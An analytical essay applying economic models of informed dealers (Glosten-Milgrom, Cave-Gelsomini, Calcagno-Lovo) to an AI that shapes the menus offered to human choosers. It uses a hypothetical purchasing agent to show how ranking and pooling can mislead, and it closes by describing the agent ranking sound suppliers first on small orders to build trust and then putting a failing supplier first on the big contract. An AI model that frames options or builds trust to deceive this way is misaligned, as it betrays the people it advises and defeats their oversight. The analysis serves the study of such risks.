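# How an informed AI could shape the options offered to human decision-makers

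## Private knowledge on the side that sets the terms

An AI system that helps people choose often also fixes the terms of the choice, for example by setting a price, drawing up a shortlist, putting one option first or making another the default. The offered terms are everything the offering party fixes before the other party chooses, and the menu is the set of options or contracts on offer. When the system can predict how the options will turn out and the chooser cannot, the system has private information, which is something relevant to the outcome that only one party knows. Terms that depend on private information can serve the chooser, as when a travel agent leaves out a hotel with building work next door. They can also lead the chooser to serve the offering party's aim instead of the chooser's own, which is called strategic framing.

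Economists studied this problem long before it came up in discussions of AI. They looked at dealers who know an asset's value and set the prices at which others trade, insurers who understand a risk better than their customers do, and proposers who alone know what will happen if the other side refuses.

A manager at a pump factory needs bearings and asks the company's AI purchasing agent for a list of suppliers and their prices. The agent finds three suppliers, Arden, Brook and Calder. It predicts from late payments and shrinking shipments that Calder will go out of business before it delivers. The manager has heard that one of the three is in trouble but doesn't know which. The agent could leave Calder off the list, put it last with a warning, or put it first because it is the cheapest and the agent has been told to favor savings. The prices listed would be accurate in all three cases.

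Similar products are already on sale. Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that companies can now give an AI agent a budget and rules and let it pick the software. Workday's brochure *Meet Procurement Agent* (2026) advertises an agent that compares bids, structures contract terms and recommends suppliers.

The same list, with Calder at the top, can imply different chances that Calder is failing, depending on how the agent orders suppliers. Under Bayes' rule, the manager multiplies the odds before seeing the list by how much likelier Calder is to come first if it is failing than if it is sound. With three suppliers and no other clue, the starting odds that Calder is the failing one are 1 to 2. Suppose the agent is careful but imperfect, putting the failing supplier first one time in ten and otherwise picking evenly between the two sound ones. Calder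 then comes first with probability 0.1 if it is failing and 0.45 if it is sound, so the odds fall to 1 to 9, a 10% chance of failure. Suppose instead that the agent favors low prices and failing firms quote low, so that the failing supplier comes first six times in ten. The same arithmetic gives odds of 3 to 2, a 60% chance. If the agent shuffles the list at random, the chance stays at one in three.

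### How dealers quote

The most fully developed models of this kind come from financial markets, where the offered terms are two numbers. A dealer posts a bid, the price at which it will buy, and an ask, the price at which it will sell. The gap between them is the spread. A quote has skew when one of the two prices is closer to the current market price than the other. Cotton (2026), in *On a Simple Relationship Between Order Imbalance, Skew and Width*, measures skew as the distance between the midpoint of the two prices and the dealer's estimate of fair value. If the market stands at 100 and a dealer quotes 98 and 101, the spread is 3 and the midpoint is 99.5, half a point below the market, because the dealer is keener to sell than to buy.

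In the usual explanation of why spreads exist, the customers have the private information. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, imagined a dealer who has no costs, doesn't mind risk and faces enough competition to earn nothing on average. Customers arrive one at a time, and the dealer can't tell which are insiders who know what the asset is worth and which are trading because they need cash or have cash to invest.

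Their worked example has an asset that will turn out to be worth either 1 or 11. Suppose the two values are equally likely, so the asset is worth 6 on average, and one customer in five is an insider. The rest buy or sell with equal probability whatever the price. If the dealer sold at 6, it would lose money, because insiders buy only when the asset is worth 11. The break-even ask is 7. Out of every hundred customers, about ten are insiders who pay 7 for an asset worth 11, which costs the dealer 40 in all. Another forty are ordinary buyers who pay 7 for an asset worth 6 on average, which earns the dealer 40. The same calculation gives a bid of 5. Through the spread of 2, ordinary customers cover the dealer's losses to insiders.

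Bayes' rule gives the same prices. A purchase has probability 0.6 if the asset is worth 11 and 0.4 if it is worth 1, so after selling one unit the dealer puts the chance of the high value at 60%, and the asset's expected value is 7. The ask is therefore the dealer's estimate *given that the next customer buys*, calculated in advance. After that sale the dealer raises its bid to 6 and its ask to about 7.92, and it updates both again after each later trade. *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (Touzo, Marsili and Zagier, 2020) gives the general formula for a simplified version and shows that the quotes depend only on how many customers have bought and how many have sold, and that both prices end up at the true value.

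More insiders mean a wider spread. If one in ten customers is an insider, the spread in the example is 1 instead of 2, but the dealer needs about four times as many trades to learn what the insiders know. Too many insiders can close the market. Glosten and Milgrom show this with ordinary customers whose willingness to pay is distributed evenly between zero and twice the expected value. If the high value has a one-in-five chance and 30% of customers are insiders, their equation for the ask has no solution, because any price high enough to cover the dealer's losses to insiders drives away too many of the ordinary customers whose trades offset those losses.

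Skew has several causes, so a lopsided quote isn't always a sign of private knowledge. A dealer holding too much stock lowers both prices to sell it. Cotton shows that even a dealer with no stock should lower its quotes if it expects more sellers than buyers. When 60% of callers are sellers, the midpoint should drop by about a fifth of the typical distance between fair value and the best rival quote. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) takes it as an axiom that informed customers widen the spread and inventory causes the skew. That simplifies modelling but isn't true in general. In the Glosten and Milgrom example, if the high value has a one-in-five chance and one customer in five is an insider, the expected value is 3 and the quotes are about 2.43 and 3.73. The ask is further from the expected value than the bid because a purchase is more surprising to the dealer than a sale.

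### When the dealer is the one who knows

In the reverse case, an informed dealer knows more about the asset's value than the customers who trade at the dealer's prices. Glosten and Milgrom cover this case in one sentence. If competition still holds profit at zero and the dealer's information includes everything the customers know, the bid and ask both equal the dealer's own estimate of the value. There is no spread because no customer can exploit better information than the dealer's, and anyone who understands the situation can read the dealer's estimate from the price.

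That result depends on competition, because an equally informed rival would undercut any dealer who tried to profit from its knowledge. Without such a rival, the dealer can choose how much its terms reveal. At one extreme, called pooling, it offers the same terms whatever it knows, so the terms reveal nothing. At the other, called separating, it offers different terms for each thing it might know, so the terms reveal what it knows. A dealer who knows whether the asset is worth 1 or 11, and quotes 5 and 7 in both cases, is pooling, and the customer who sees the quote still thinks the odds are even. A dealer who quotes 10 and 12 for the good asset and 0 and 2 for the bad one is separating. Mixtures of the two are also possible. *Single-bank proprietary platforms* (Cave and Gelsomini, 2012) proved that both extremes can persist as stable outcomes when a single dealer faces only uninformed customers.

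Signaling private knowledge through the terms of an offer can prevent some trades. Jullien and Mariotti (2002), in *Auction and the Informed Seller Problem*, study a seller who knows the quality of a good and announces a reserve price before an auction. Buyers infer quality from the reserve. A high reserve is believable only if the owner of a poor item wouldn't want to copy it, so some good items go unsold that would have sold if everyone had known their quality.

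Real customers do read quotes this way. *Bid ask price competition with asymmetric information between market makers* (2019) describes work by Heidle and Li (2004) on Nasdaq dealers who knew about analysts' reports. Those dealers moved only one side of the quote, making the bid more aggressive when the report was good and the ask more aggressive when it was bad. *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues, 2025) describes clients in currency and bond dealing, nicknamed "skew sniffers", who study a dealer's lopsided prices to work out which way its inventory leans and then trade ahead of the dealer. The paper also explains how dealers can adjust their quotes to reveal less, so the party setting the terms can also learn how those terms look to others.

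One reason a dealer might be better informed than its customers is that information can be cheap and most customers may not be looking for it. Rüdiger and Vigier's *Who Acquires Information in Dealer Markets?* models a market where dealers and profit-seeking traders can pay the same fee to learn whether an asset is worth 0 or 1. A dealer earns the fee back from people who trade out of need. When the fee is small, nearly every dealer pays it. The few who don't are left with the orders that informed rivals didn't want, so they quote very defensively. Profit-seeking traders then don't buy the information, because there is almost no one they could use it against. At high fees the pattern reverses. When 30% of traders are profit-seeking, dealers stay uninformed once the fee passes about 0.23.

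Dealers also learn from the client orders they handle. *Taking Orders and Taking Notes* treats these orders as a source of information in US Treasury auctions. Wang and Zou (2022), using evidence from UK government bonds, argue that dealers sometimes give a well-informed client a better price because seeing that client's order helps them set their next quote. According to Treasury & Risk's *Banks share private information to snag debt trades* (2025), a study of insurers' bond trades found that the insurers most important to a dealer made the best-timed trades ahead of mergers, especially when the dealer's bank was working on the deal.

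Measured profits support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Drame (2020), in *Limit Order Book (LOB) shape modeling*, studied US Treasury futures over 144 trading days and divided quote suppliers' orders by whether they arrived within ten milliseconds of the previous trade. The faster orders stayed profitable when measured against later prices, while the slower ones didn't. Drame calls the faster group informed, but reacting quickly to public news would produce much the same result.

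The conditions in Rüdiger and Vigier's model describe the factory manager's position fairly well. The purchasing agent can read ten thousand payment records with very little effort. The manager came to buy bearings and has neither the time nor the data to check.

### How far the comparison goes

Shaping the offer differs from two other ways of using private information, and all three can occur in one exchange. If the agent writes "Calder is reliable" beside the list, economists call that cheap talk, a claim that the sender can make freely, that the listener can't verify and that leaves the options unchanged. If the agent decides whether to attach Calder's audit report, that is persuasion in the technical sense, where the sender chooses what evidence the receiver sees and the receiver knows that somebody chose it. If the agent drops Arden from the list or raises a price, it shapes the offer,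 changing what the manager can have regardless of what the manager believes.

The parts of the dealer's market line up with the AI case roughly as follows.

| Dealer market | AI system and human chooser |
|---|---|
| Informed dealer | AI system that predicts outcomes better than the chooser can |
| Quote: bid and ask | Offered option, with its price, place in the order and wording |
| Customer who needs to trade | Person who needs something from the menu |
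| What the asset proves to be worth | How the chosen option turns out |
| Trading profit | The AI's objective, as its training and instructions have shaped it |
| Customer leaves without trading | Person rejects the whole menu |
| Rival dealer | Another source of options |

The profit row is the least reliable. Glosten and Milgrom's ask of 7 is the price at which a loss of 40 is offset by a gain of 40. A purchasing agent whose top recommendation goes bankrupt loses nothing unless its training or instructions include that loss. No break-even condition sets its terms, so the models' magnitudes don't transfer. Their reasoning about when to reveal and when to conceal information might. It still applies, with the system's objective in place of money, if that objective ranks outcomes consistently and the system's offers respond to what it predicts.

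A dealer's customer knows that the dealer wants to buy low and sell high, and so knows which way to discount a suspicious quote. The manager may not know whether the agent is careful or chases low prices. If both seem equally likely, seeing Calder at the top of the list raises the estimated chance of failure only from 33% to 35%. The list would be very informative if the manager knew which kind of agent wrote it, whichever kind it was, but uncertainty about the agent's aim removes nearly all of that information. It is fair to assume that professional currency traders will see through a self-interested quote, but because of this uncertainty, the same assumption needs an argument when the chooser is a busy manager facing a system whose instructions somebody else wrote.

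Customers in the dealer models can always leave, which limits how bad the terms can get. A factory whose production line will stop on Friday without a deal can't leave, and neither can an employee whose company uses only one purchasing system. The right to refuse protects people even less when only the AI system knows what would happen after a refusal. This is a problem of agenda control, the power to decide which options decision-makers are offered.

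Bias is also harder to measure in a list of options than in a dealer's quote. A dealer quotes both a buying and a selling price, and their midpoint can be compared with the public market price to show, for example, that it is half a point low. A list of three suppliers has no midpoint, so to show that it favours Calder, and by how much, someone first has to establish what the list would have looked like if the agent had known nothing about Calder's payments.

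## What one informed dealer's prices reveal

A single dealer who knows what an asset is worth can earn the same profit by revealing that knowledge as by hiding it. Cave and Gelsomini derive this from a model of online platforms where one bank trades currencies with its clients. The dealer knows the asset's value, v, while most customers know only how likely each possible value is. The dealer posts a bid and an ask and accepts every order at those prices, up to a fixed size. Half of these customers need to buy and half need to sell, for reasons outside the market, such as a bill due in dollars. Each gains an extra ε per unit from making the trade they need. They can't go to another dealer, but they can leave without trading.

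A buyer will pay up to ε more than the asset seems to be worth, and a seller will accept up to ε less. The widest spread at which both will trade is therefore 2ε, centered on what customers believe the asset is worth.

If the dealer sells as often as it buys, its profit doesn't depend on the true value, v. It earns the ask minus v on each sale and v minus the bid on each purchase, so one sale and one purchase together earn the ask minus the bid. The most the dealer can earn is ε per unit traded, and it can earn this in two different equilibria. In the pooling equilibrium, it always quotes the expected value plus and minus ε, while in the separating equilibrium, it quotes v plus and minus ε. Both are equilibria because customers' beliefs match what the dealer does and nobody can do better by acting differently.

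### An asset worth 90 or 110

Suppose v is 90 or 110 with equal probability and ε is 2. A pooling dealer quotes 98 and 102 in either case. A separating dealer quotes 88 and 92 when v is 90, and 108 and 112 when v is 110.

If the asset is worth 90 and the dealer pools, each buyer pays 102 and loses 10 after counting the benefit of 2 from trading. Each seller receives 98 and gains 10, counting the same benefit. The dealer makes 12 on each sale and loses 8 on each purchase, an average profit of 2 per trade. If the asset is worth 110, sellers lose and buyers gain.

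At the revealing prices, every customer breaks even because the spread uses up the benefit of trading. Customers at the pooled prices also expect to break even before they know which asset they are getting. The dealer's silence therefore moves money between customers without adding to the dealer's income. An auditor who looked only at the dealer's profit would see 2 per customer either way.

The dealer has no reason to change these prices, given how customers would react. Suppose customers estimate the asset's value as the midpoint of any quote. If the dealer widens the spread beyond 4, buyers and sellers both leave. If it moves both prices up or down together, it still earns 2. The customers' rule is also right in both equilibria, since the midpoint is 100 when the dealer pools and v when it separates.

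### Customers who ignore the quote

Cave and Gelsomini's proof of the pooling equilibrium assumes that customers still expect the asset to be worth 100 whatever quote they see. Taken literally, that assumption would break the equilibrium. A dealer who knew the asset was worth 90 could leave the ask at 102 and cut the bid to 90. Sellers, still thinking the asset worth 100, would refuse to sell, but buyers would go on paying 102. The dealer would earn 12 from half of its customers, an average of 6 instead of 2. Pooling survives only if buyers notice the low bid and become suspicious.

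The paper deals separately with naive customers, who draw no inference from prices, and finds this same one-sided quote. When v is below 98, the dealer keeps the ask at 102 and sets the bid at v or lower. When v is above 102, it keeps the bid at 98 and raises the ask to v or higher. It trades with both sides only when v is between 98 and 102. The paper's text limits this result to markets with some informed customers, but the arithmetic holds without them.

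Buyers of the bad asset lose 10 each, as they did under pooling, but the dealer now gets the money. The sellers who would have gained 10 don't trade. Anyone who knew that the dealer normally quotes 98 and 102 could also work out that the news was bad from a bid of 90 and an ask of 102, which have a midpoint of 96. The Nasdaq dealers in Heidle and Li's study also moved one price at a time, but they improved the price on the side they wanted to trade, whereas this dealer worsens the price on the other side.

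### Three buyers for every seller

Honesty costs the dealer nothing because there are equal numbers of buyers and sellers, and Cave and Gelsomini leave other cases to future work. An invented example, not from their paper, shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose there are three buyers for every seller, and the dealer has enough stock to supply them.

A dealer who knows that the asset is worth 90 could quote 108 and 112, as if it were worth 110. If customers believe the quote, the dealer makes 22 on each of three sales and loses 18 on one purchase, for a total profit of 48 from four customers, or 12 each. The honest quote of 88 and 92 earns 2 each. Customers who can work this out will stop believing high quotes, and the separating equilibrium no longer holds.

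In general, the dealer's profit per customer is ε + overstatement × (share of buyers − share of sellers), where the overstatement is the quoted midpoint minus v. A small imbalance between buyers and sellers is enough to make lying more profitable than honesty. With 51% buyers, passing off the bad asset as the good one earns 2.4 per customer instead of 2.

Pooling fails in the three-to-one market too. If a dealer with the good asset bids 98 and asks 102, it loses 8 on each of three sales and makes 12 on one purchase, an average loss of 3 per customer, so it would rather not trade. It could make a high quote believable by refusing to sell, for example by bidding 108 and asking a price no buyer would pay. A dealer with the bad asset wouldn't copy that, because it would only overpay sellers. But the dealer with the good asset would then earn 2 from a quarter of its customers and nothing from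 the rest, and no buyer would get the asset. The good items left unsold in Jullien and Mariotti's auctions are a similar loss.

An AI system's offers to people often go in only one direction, and the balanced market is a poor guide to those cases. The factory manager in the bearings example, for instance, only buys. If a system gains when such users overestimate an option, it has no second group of users on whom the same exaggeration would lose it money.

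### What informed customers change

Some customers may know v as well as the dealer does. In Cave and Gelsomini's model, these customers have no outside need to trade. They buy if the ask is below v, sell if the bid is above v, and otherwise don't trade.

Informed customers don't disturb the separating equilibrium, because the asset's value, v, always lies between the two revealing prices. But they make pooling costly for the dealer. Suppose 10 customers in 100 are informed, the asset is worth 90, and the dealer quotes 98 and 102. The dealer makes 540 from 45 ordinary buyers and loses 360 to 45 ordinary sellers. It loses another 80 to the informed customers, who all sell at 98. Its total profit is 100, or 1 per customer.

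The pooled quote can still be an equilibrium, even though the true value is well outside it and the dealer knows that some customers are exploiting the gap, because ordinary customers pay enough to cover the loss. The dealer breaks even when 20% of customers are informed. Above that share, it would rather post prices at which nobody trades. In general, every possible value must be within ε/(informed share) of the expected value. If values have no upper or lower limit, the dealer can't use a single quote for all of them, but it can still use one for a group of nearby values.

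The table gives the dealer's average profit per customer, informed customers included, when the asset is worth 90.

| Informed share | Revealing quote, 88 and 92 | Pooled quote, 98 and 102 | One-sided quote, 90 and 102, to naive customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 1.4 | −1.0 | 4.2 |

Informed customers do little to help naive ones. They can't profit from the one-sided quote, because selling an asset worth 90 at a bid of 90 earns nothing, and naive buyers keep paying 102.

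Informed customers make lying more costly. In the three-to-one market, a dealer who quotes 108 for an asset worth 90 loses 18 to every informed customer. If informed customers trade the same amount as everyone else, about 36% of all customers would have to be informed before the dealer earned more by quoting honestly.

### Which beliefs are reasonable

With 10% of customers informed, a dealer with the bad asset earns 1 per customer at the pooled quote and could earn 1.8 at the revealing one. It doesn't switch because customers might misread the change. Suppose it bids 88.5 and asks 91.5 instead. If ordinary customers see even a 5% chance that the asset is worth 110, they value it at 91, so sellers want at least 89 and refuse the bid. The dealer then sells to only 45 of every 100 customers, at a profit of 1.5 each. That averages 0.675 per customer, less than the 1 it earned at the pooled quote.

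Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion (1987) tests whether such suspicions make sense. When customers see an unexpected quote, they should rule out any dealer who couldn't have gained from posting it, however customers might sensibly have responded. If some dealer would then be sure to do better by posting that quote, the equilibrium fails.

In this example the suspicion doesn't make sense. At quotes of 88.5 and 91.5, a dealer with the good asset could make at most 135 from the 90 ordinary customers, and it would lose 185 to the 10 informed customers, who would all buy at 91.5. It was making 100 at the pooled quote, so it would never switch. Customers should therefore conclude that the asset is worth 90. Both sides then trade, and the dealer with the bad asset earns 1.35 per customer instead of 1, so the pooled quote fails the test.

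The same argument works for any informed share above zero. When fewer customers are informed, the dealer has to quote closer to 88 and 92, but some such quote is always profitable. If no customers are informed, pooling passes because it already earns the dealer the maximum.

Cave and Gelsomini also prove a more general limit. An equilibrium fails the criterion if, at even one possible value of the asset, the dealer earns less than half of what it could extract from ordinary customers. This is because a dealer can always post a spread slightly narrower than ε around the true value. Every ordinary customer then prefers trading to leaving, whatever they believe, and the dealer earns half the spread whether they buy or sell. The limit rules out equilibria in which nobody trades. It also restricts how far the asset's value, v, can be outside the quoted prices. With ε at 2 and 10% of customers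 informed, v can be at most 9 away from the nearer price.

The criterion doesn't guarantee that v lies inside the quote in every market. If values have no upper or lower limit and most customers are uninformed, every equilibrium that meets the half-profit condition satisfies the criterion. For any unexpected quote, some other possible dealer could have gained by posting it if customers had misread it, so customers can't tell who posted it. A dealer that uses one quote for a group of nearby values can therefore keep trading even when v lies outside that quote.

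The criterion assumes that people seeing an unfamiliar quote can work out which dealers might have profited from it. The wider set of equilibria, which includes pooling with up to 20% informed customers, seems the safer prediction for customers less expert than currency traders.

### Dealers who promise noisy prices

A dealer could also reveal only part of what it knows by adding random noise to its prices. *The Information Content of Specialist Pricing* (Gould and Verrecchia, 1985) models a specialist, the dealer responsible for a stock on an exchange, who has private information and chooses a pricing rule. The price is a linear function of the specialist's information plus random noise. Traders know the rule and decide how much to trade at the price it produces.

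According to the summary in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Insider Trading on the Stock Market* (Laffont and Maskin, 1990), this dealer profits from blurring its information with noise when the other traders also have private information, but is worse off doing so when it alone is informed. The second result may come from allowing only straight-line rules, since Cripps (1986) found some pooling worthwhile in a related model with fewer restrictions.

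Laffont and Maskin's main objection is that the dealer has to commit to the rule before learning anything. Many traders enter a market only because they have learned something, so they have no earlier chance to commit. Even a dealer who had committed would usually want to charge a different price once it knew the value. Customers would find it hard to tell that the dealer had broken its promise, because the promised noise could have produced any single price. A dealer that traded often might keep its promise to protect its reputation, but Laffont and Maskin think this would require quite sophisticated customers.

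The objection is weaker for software. A company can commit to a pricing program before the program sees any data, and an outsider with access can rerun it to check that the noise is random. But that commitment is only as reliable as the controls on changing the program or its instructions.

Laffont and Maskin's model doesn't rely on a promise to add noise. One large trader knows an asset's average return and names a price, and many small owners decide how much to sell. They assume that the large trader can steer the market to whichever equilibrium it likes best, perhaps by announcing it in advance. Unlike a promise to add noise, this announcement is one the trader has no reason to break later. When the possible average returns are close together, the trader prefers to pool, which means naming the same price whatever the return is, so that the price doesn't reveal it.

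An invented example shows why. Suppose the asset is worth 96 or 100 with equal probability. Owners sell everything if the price equals what they think the asset is worth, and a tenth less of their stock for every 1 the price falls below that. If everyone knew the value, the trader would do best to offer 5 below it, buying half the stock and earning 2.5 for each unit that owners hold. But a trader who alone knows the asset is worth 100 could earn 4.5 by offering 91, if owners took that to mean it was worth 96. A low offer is believable only if a trader who knew the asset was worth 100 wouldn't gain by making it. This requires an offer of about 88.1, at which owners sell only 21% of their stock and the trader earns about 1.7. On average, revealing the value therefore earns 2.1, while offering 93 in both cases earns 2.5.

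The owners also do better under pooling in Laffont and Maskin's model, because they avoid the very low price that makes a bad report believable. This depends on all the small traders being sellers, since small buyers would benefit from the low price and might prefer the large trader to reveal what it knows. If the possible values are far enough apart, pooling is no longer possible, because owners won't accept a price the trader would pay for the worse asset when theirs might be very valuable.

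## Quotes meant to mislead in repeated dealing

Unlike a dealer who quotes only once, a dealer who quotes many times can lose a little money today to mislead others about what it knows, then earn more later from their mistake. In *Bid ask price competition with asymmetric information between market makers* (2006), Riccardo Calcagno and Stefano Lovo worked out when this is profitable.

In the model, an asset is worth either 1 or 0. One dealer knows which. Its rivals know which dealer has the information, but know only the probability p that the value is 1. Trading lasts a fixed number of rounds, after which a public report reveals the value. In each round, all the dealers simultaneously post a bid and an ask, each good for one unit. One customer sells a unit to the highest bidder and another buys a unit at the lowest ask. These customers know nothing about the asset and trade at any price.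 Every quote is public and carries the dealer's name, so the rivals can use the informed dealer's past quotes to revise p.

So rival dealers, rather than customers, try to infer what the informed dealer knows from its prices. The informed dealer has good news if the value is 1 and bad news if it is 0.

### A single round

The dealer wants to buy when it has good news. It sets its ask at 1, where it would lose nothing by selling, and competes only on its bid. When it has bad news, it bids 0 and competes only on its ask.

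The rivals have a harder problem because they know less about the asset. If a rival always bid 0.4, the informed dealer would bid slightly more whenever the asset was worth 1 and stay out whenever it was worth 0, so the rival would buy only worthless assets. This is called the winner's curse. Winning suggests that the asset is worth less, because a rival is more likely to win when a better-informed bidder didn't want it. The rival therefore has to bid less than the asset seems to be worth, and it also has to be unpredictable. Both sides end up choosing prices at random with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

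The table gives those probabilities. Competitive bids lie between 0 and p, and competitive asks between p and 1.

| Dealer | Chance that its bid is below x | Chance that its ask is below x |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | (1 − p)/(1 − x) | (x − p)/x |
| Informed, good news | (1 − p)x / (p(1 − x)) | Always asks 1 |
| Informed, bad news | Always bids 0 | (x − p) / ((1 − p)x) |

The rival bids exactly 0 with probability 1 − p and asks exactly 1 with probability p, so it often stays out of the competition on one side or the other.

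A dealer with good news that bids x gains 1 − x if it wins, and it wins with probability (1 − p)/(1 − x). Its expected gain is therefore 1 − p whatever x is, so it is willing to pick its bid at random. By the same reasoning, a dealer with bad news has an expected gain of p.

The rival breaks even. Suppose p is 0.5 and the rival bids 0.4 in a hundred such rounds. In the 50 rounds where the asset is worthless, the rival always wins and loses 20 in total. In the 50 where the asset is worth 1, the rival wins two times in three and gains 0.6 each time, for a total of 20. The asset is worth 0.5 on average across all rounds, but only 0.4 on average in the rounds the rival wins, which is what the rival paid.

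| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's average bid | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Rival's average ask | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Informed dealer's profit, good news | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Informed dealer's profit, bad news | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Suppose the rivals put the probability p that the asset is worth 1 at 0.9. The dealer's profit equals the rivals' error, which is 0.1 if the asset is worth 1 and 0.9 if it is worth 0, so the dealer's knowledge is worth nine times as much in the second case. If there is another round to come, it is therefore worth paying to increase that error.

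The buying half of this solution comes from *Competitive Bidding and Proprietary Information*, in which Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Webber showed that less informed bidders expect to earn nothing against a better-informed one. Calcagno and Lovo added the selling half and took from the auction literature the claim that the single round has only one equilibrium. The published proof of that claim contained a mistake, which Dubra (2004) found and corrected in *A Correction to Uniqueness in “Competitive Bidding and Proprietary Information”*.

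In a game with a single round, the dealer's quotes reveal its private information. Anyone who sees an ask of 1 beside a serious bid knows that the dealer has good news, but this does the dealer no harm because the game is already over.

### Why the secret can't come out early

The same openness would be expensive if more rounds followed. Calcagno and Lovo show in Theorem 2 that there is no equilibrium in which the informed dealer is certain to reveal its knowledge before the last round.

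The proof assumes the opposite and shows how a dealer could then cheat. Suppose everyone expects the dealer's quotes to reveal the secret in some earlier round. From then on, all dealers would quote the true value and earn nothing. That makes this round the last one that matters, so the dealers play it like the single round above, and a dealer with good news earns 1 − p.

Suppose that dealer instead quotes as it would have after bad news, bidding 0 and asking slightly less than 1. It may sell a unit, but at a price so close to the true value that it loses almost nothing. The rivals, who expect honest quotes, conclude that the asset is worthless and in the next round post a bid and an ask of 0. The dealer then bids slightly above 0 and buys an asset worth 1 for almost nothing. Its profit is nearly 1, compared with 0.5 from honesty if p was 0.5, or 0.1 if p was 0.9. Since the dealer would always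 cheat, the rivals can't expect honest quotes, and the supposed equilibrium cannot hold.

Calcagno and Lovo report that the theorem also holds when the asset's value can lie anywhere between two limits, rather than being one of only two possible values, although they don't know whether that version has an equilibrium.

In older models of insider trading, insiders hide their trades among those of anonymous customers. This dealer has no such customers to hide among, so it has to add its own noise. An insider who must publish every trade is in a similar position. In *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making* (2026), such a trader adds a random amount to each order so that others can't work out exactly what the trader knows. So making offers public doesn't by itself make them informative.

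### When a dealer acts against its own news

Theorem 2 rules out honest quotes in early rounds but doesn't specify what the informed dealer does instead. Calcagno and Lovo's Proposition 3 describes one equilibrium. In each round the informed dealer tries either to buy or to sell, never both, and sets its other price at a level where it expects not to trade. Sometimes it deliberately picks the wrong side, trying to sell an asset it knows is worth 1 or to buy one it knows is worthless.

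Whether a misleading quote is worthwhile depends on how many rounds are left and how close the rivals' estimate is to the truth. More rounds give the dealer longer to profit from a false belief, and a closer estimate means the dealer loses less on the misleading trade. If the asset is worth 1 and the rivals think it is worth 0.95, the dealer can pose as a seller by asking a little over 0.95, and it loses at most 0.05 on the sale. If they think it is worth 0.1, the dealer would have to ask little more than 0.1 and would risk losing almost 0.9.

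A dealer with good news sometimes misleads if p is above 2^(1 − τ), where τ is the number of rounds left, including the current one. A dealer with bad news sometimes misleads if p is below 1 − 2^(1 − τ).

| Rounds left (τ) | Good news: may mislead if p is above | Bad news: may mislead if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (never) | 0 (never) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

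In the last round nobody misleads, because there is no later round to profit from. With two rounds left, one of the dealers may mislead, and which one depends on whether the rivals' estimate is above or below 0.5. With three rounds left, both may mislead if the estimate is between 0.25 and 0.75, and with ten, both may mislead at nearly any estimate.

With two rounds and p = 0.6, the estimate is above 0.5, so a dealer sometimes misleads when the news is good but never when it is bad.

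A dealer with good news can bid for the asset. That earns 0.4 now and nothing afterwards, because the rivals then know that the value is 1. Or it can pose as a seller, for example by asking 0.75. The rival asks more than that 40% of the time, and the dealer then sells an asset worth 1 for 0.75, so it loses 0.1 on average. Its low bid sometimes ties with the rival's and wins, which earns back about 0.045. The rivals now put the chance of the high value at about 0.545, so the dealer earns about 0.455 in the last round, which brings its total to 0.4, the same as if it had bid for the asset at the start.

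Since the two courses pay the same, the dealer can choose between them at random, and in equilibrium it poses as a seller two times in three when the asset is worth 1. Out of a hundred assets, 60 are worth 1 and 40 are worth 0. The dealer tries to sell all 40 of the bad ones and 40 of the good ones, so a rival who sees it trying to sell faces even odds on average, though the exact estimate depends on the price asked. The dealer tries to buy the other 20, and a rival who sees this knows that the asset is worth 1.

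When the news is bad, however, the dealer does better to sell from the start. An ask of 0.75 earns 0.3 on average this round and about 0.545 in the next, minus 0.045 lost to tied bids, for a total of 0.8. To pose as a buyer, the dealer would have to bid just over 0.5. It would win 80% of the time and pay for a worthless asset, losing 0.4 on average. Its rivals would then be sure that the value was 1, and the dealer could sell for nearly that much in the last round, which would leave it with a total of 0.6.

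A dealer with good news gains nothing by misleading its rivals. Good news is worth 0.4 whether there is one round or two, while bad news is worth 0.6 with one round and 0.8 with two. The extra round benefits only the dealer with bad news, who never misleads, because the rivals can't treat an attempt to sell as a sure sign of bad news when a dealer with good news sometimes tries to sell too. The rivals are not fooled on average, because their even odds are correct, but they are wrong about particular assets.

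When p is exactly 0.5 and two rounds remain, every dealer bids and asks 0.5 in the first round, which is called pooling. The informed dealer earns nothing in that round and its rivals learn nothing. The informed dealer then makes its whole profit of 0.5 in the last round.

With three rounds left and p at 0.6, an attempt to buy moves the rivals' estimate to between 0.5 and 1, and an attempt to sell moves it to between 0 and 0.5, so even these attempts are no longer proof.

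### How rivals come to follow

The rivals still learn something from each quote, because the informed dealer tries to buy more often when the news is good than when it is bad. So their prices follow the informed dealer's one round later, an effect known as price leadership.

In the example with p = 0.6, suppose that the informed dealer asks 0.65 in the first round. The rivals' estimate falls to about 0.41, and in the last round they bid 0.10 and ask 0.78 on average. If the dealer had asked 0.90, their estimate would have been about 0.62 and their average quotes 0.25 and 0.92. A serious bid would have raised both prices to 1. The rivals' earlier quotes don't affect the informed dealer's later ones, because the rivals have no information that it lacks. Studies of currency and share dealers have found leaders and followers of this kind.

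In each round, only one of the leader's two prices is informative, because the leader sets the other so that it won't win the trade. Others may follow the leader even if it doesn't post the best price in the market.

In Calcagno and Lovo's calculations for a game of five rounds, uncertainty about the value falls slowly at first and fastest at the end. As the public report approaches, the dealer has less time to profit from misleading its rivals, so it trades more often on what it knows. This worsens the rivals' winner's curse. They quote more cautiously, and the gap between the best bid and the best ask is widest in the final rounds. By contrast, this gap tends to shrink over time in Glosten and Milgrom's market, where the dealer learns from its customers.

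### An adviser with more decisions ahead

An AI adviser that repeatedly makes offers to the same person may face a similar choice between using its knowledge now and saving it for later. Suppose the purchasing agent in the bearings example has instructions to favor savings, and Calder, the failing supplier, is always cheapest. Putting Calder first would save $200 on each of five small orders and $5,000 on the annual contract. The agent could put sound suppliers first on the small orders, which would give up $1,000 in savings and leave the manager believing that the lists rank suppliers by reliability. It could then put Calder first on the annual contract.

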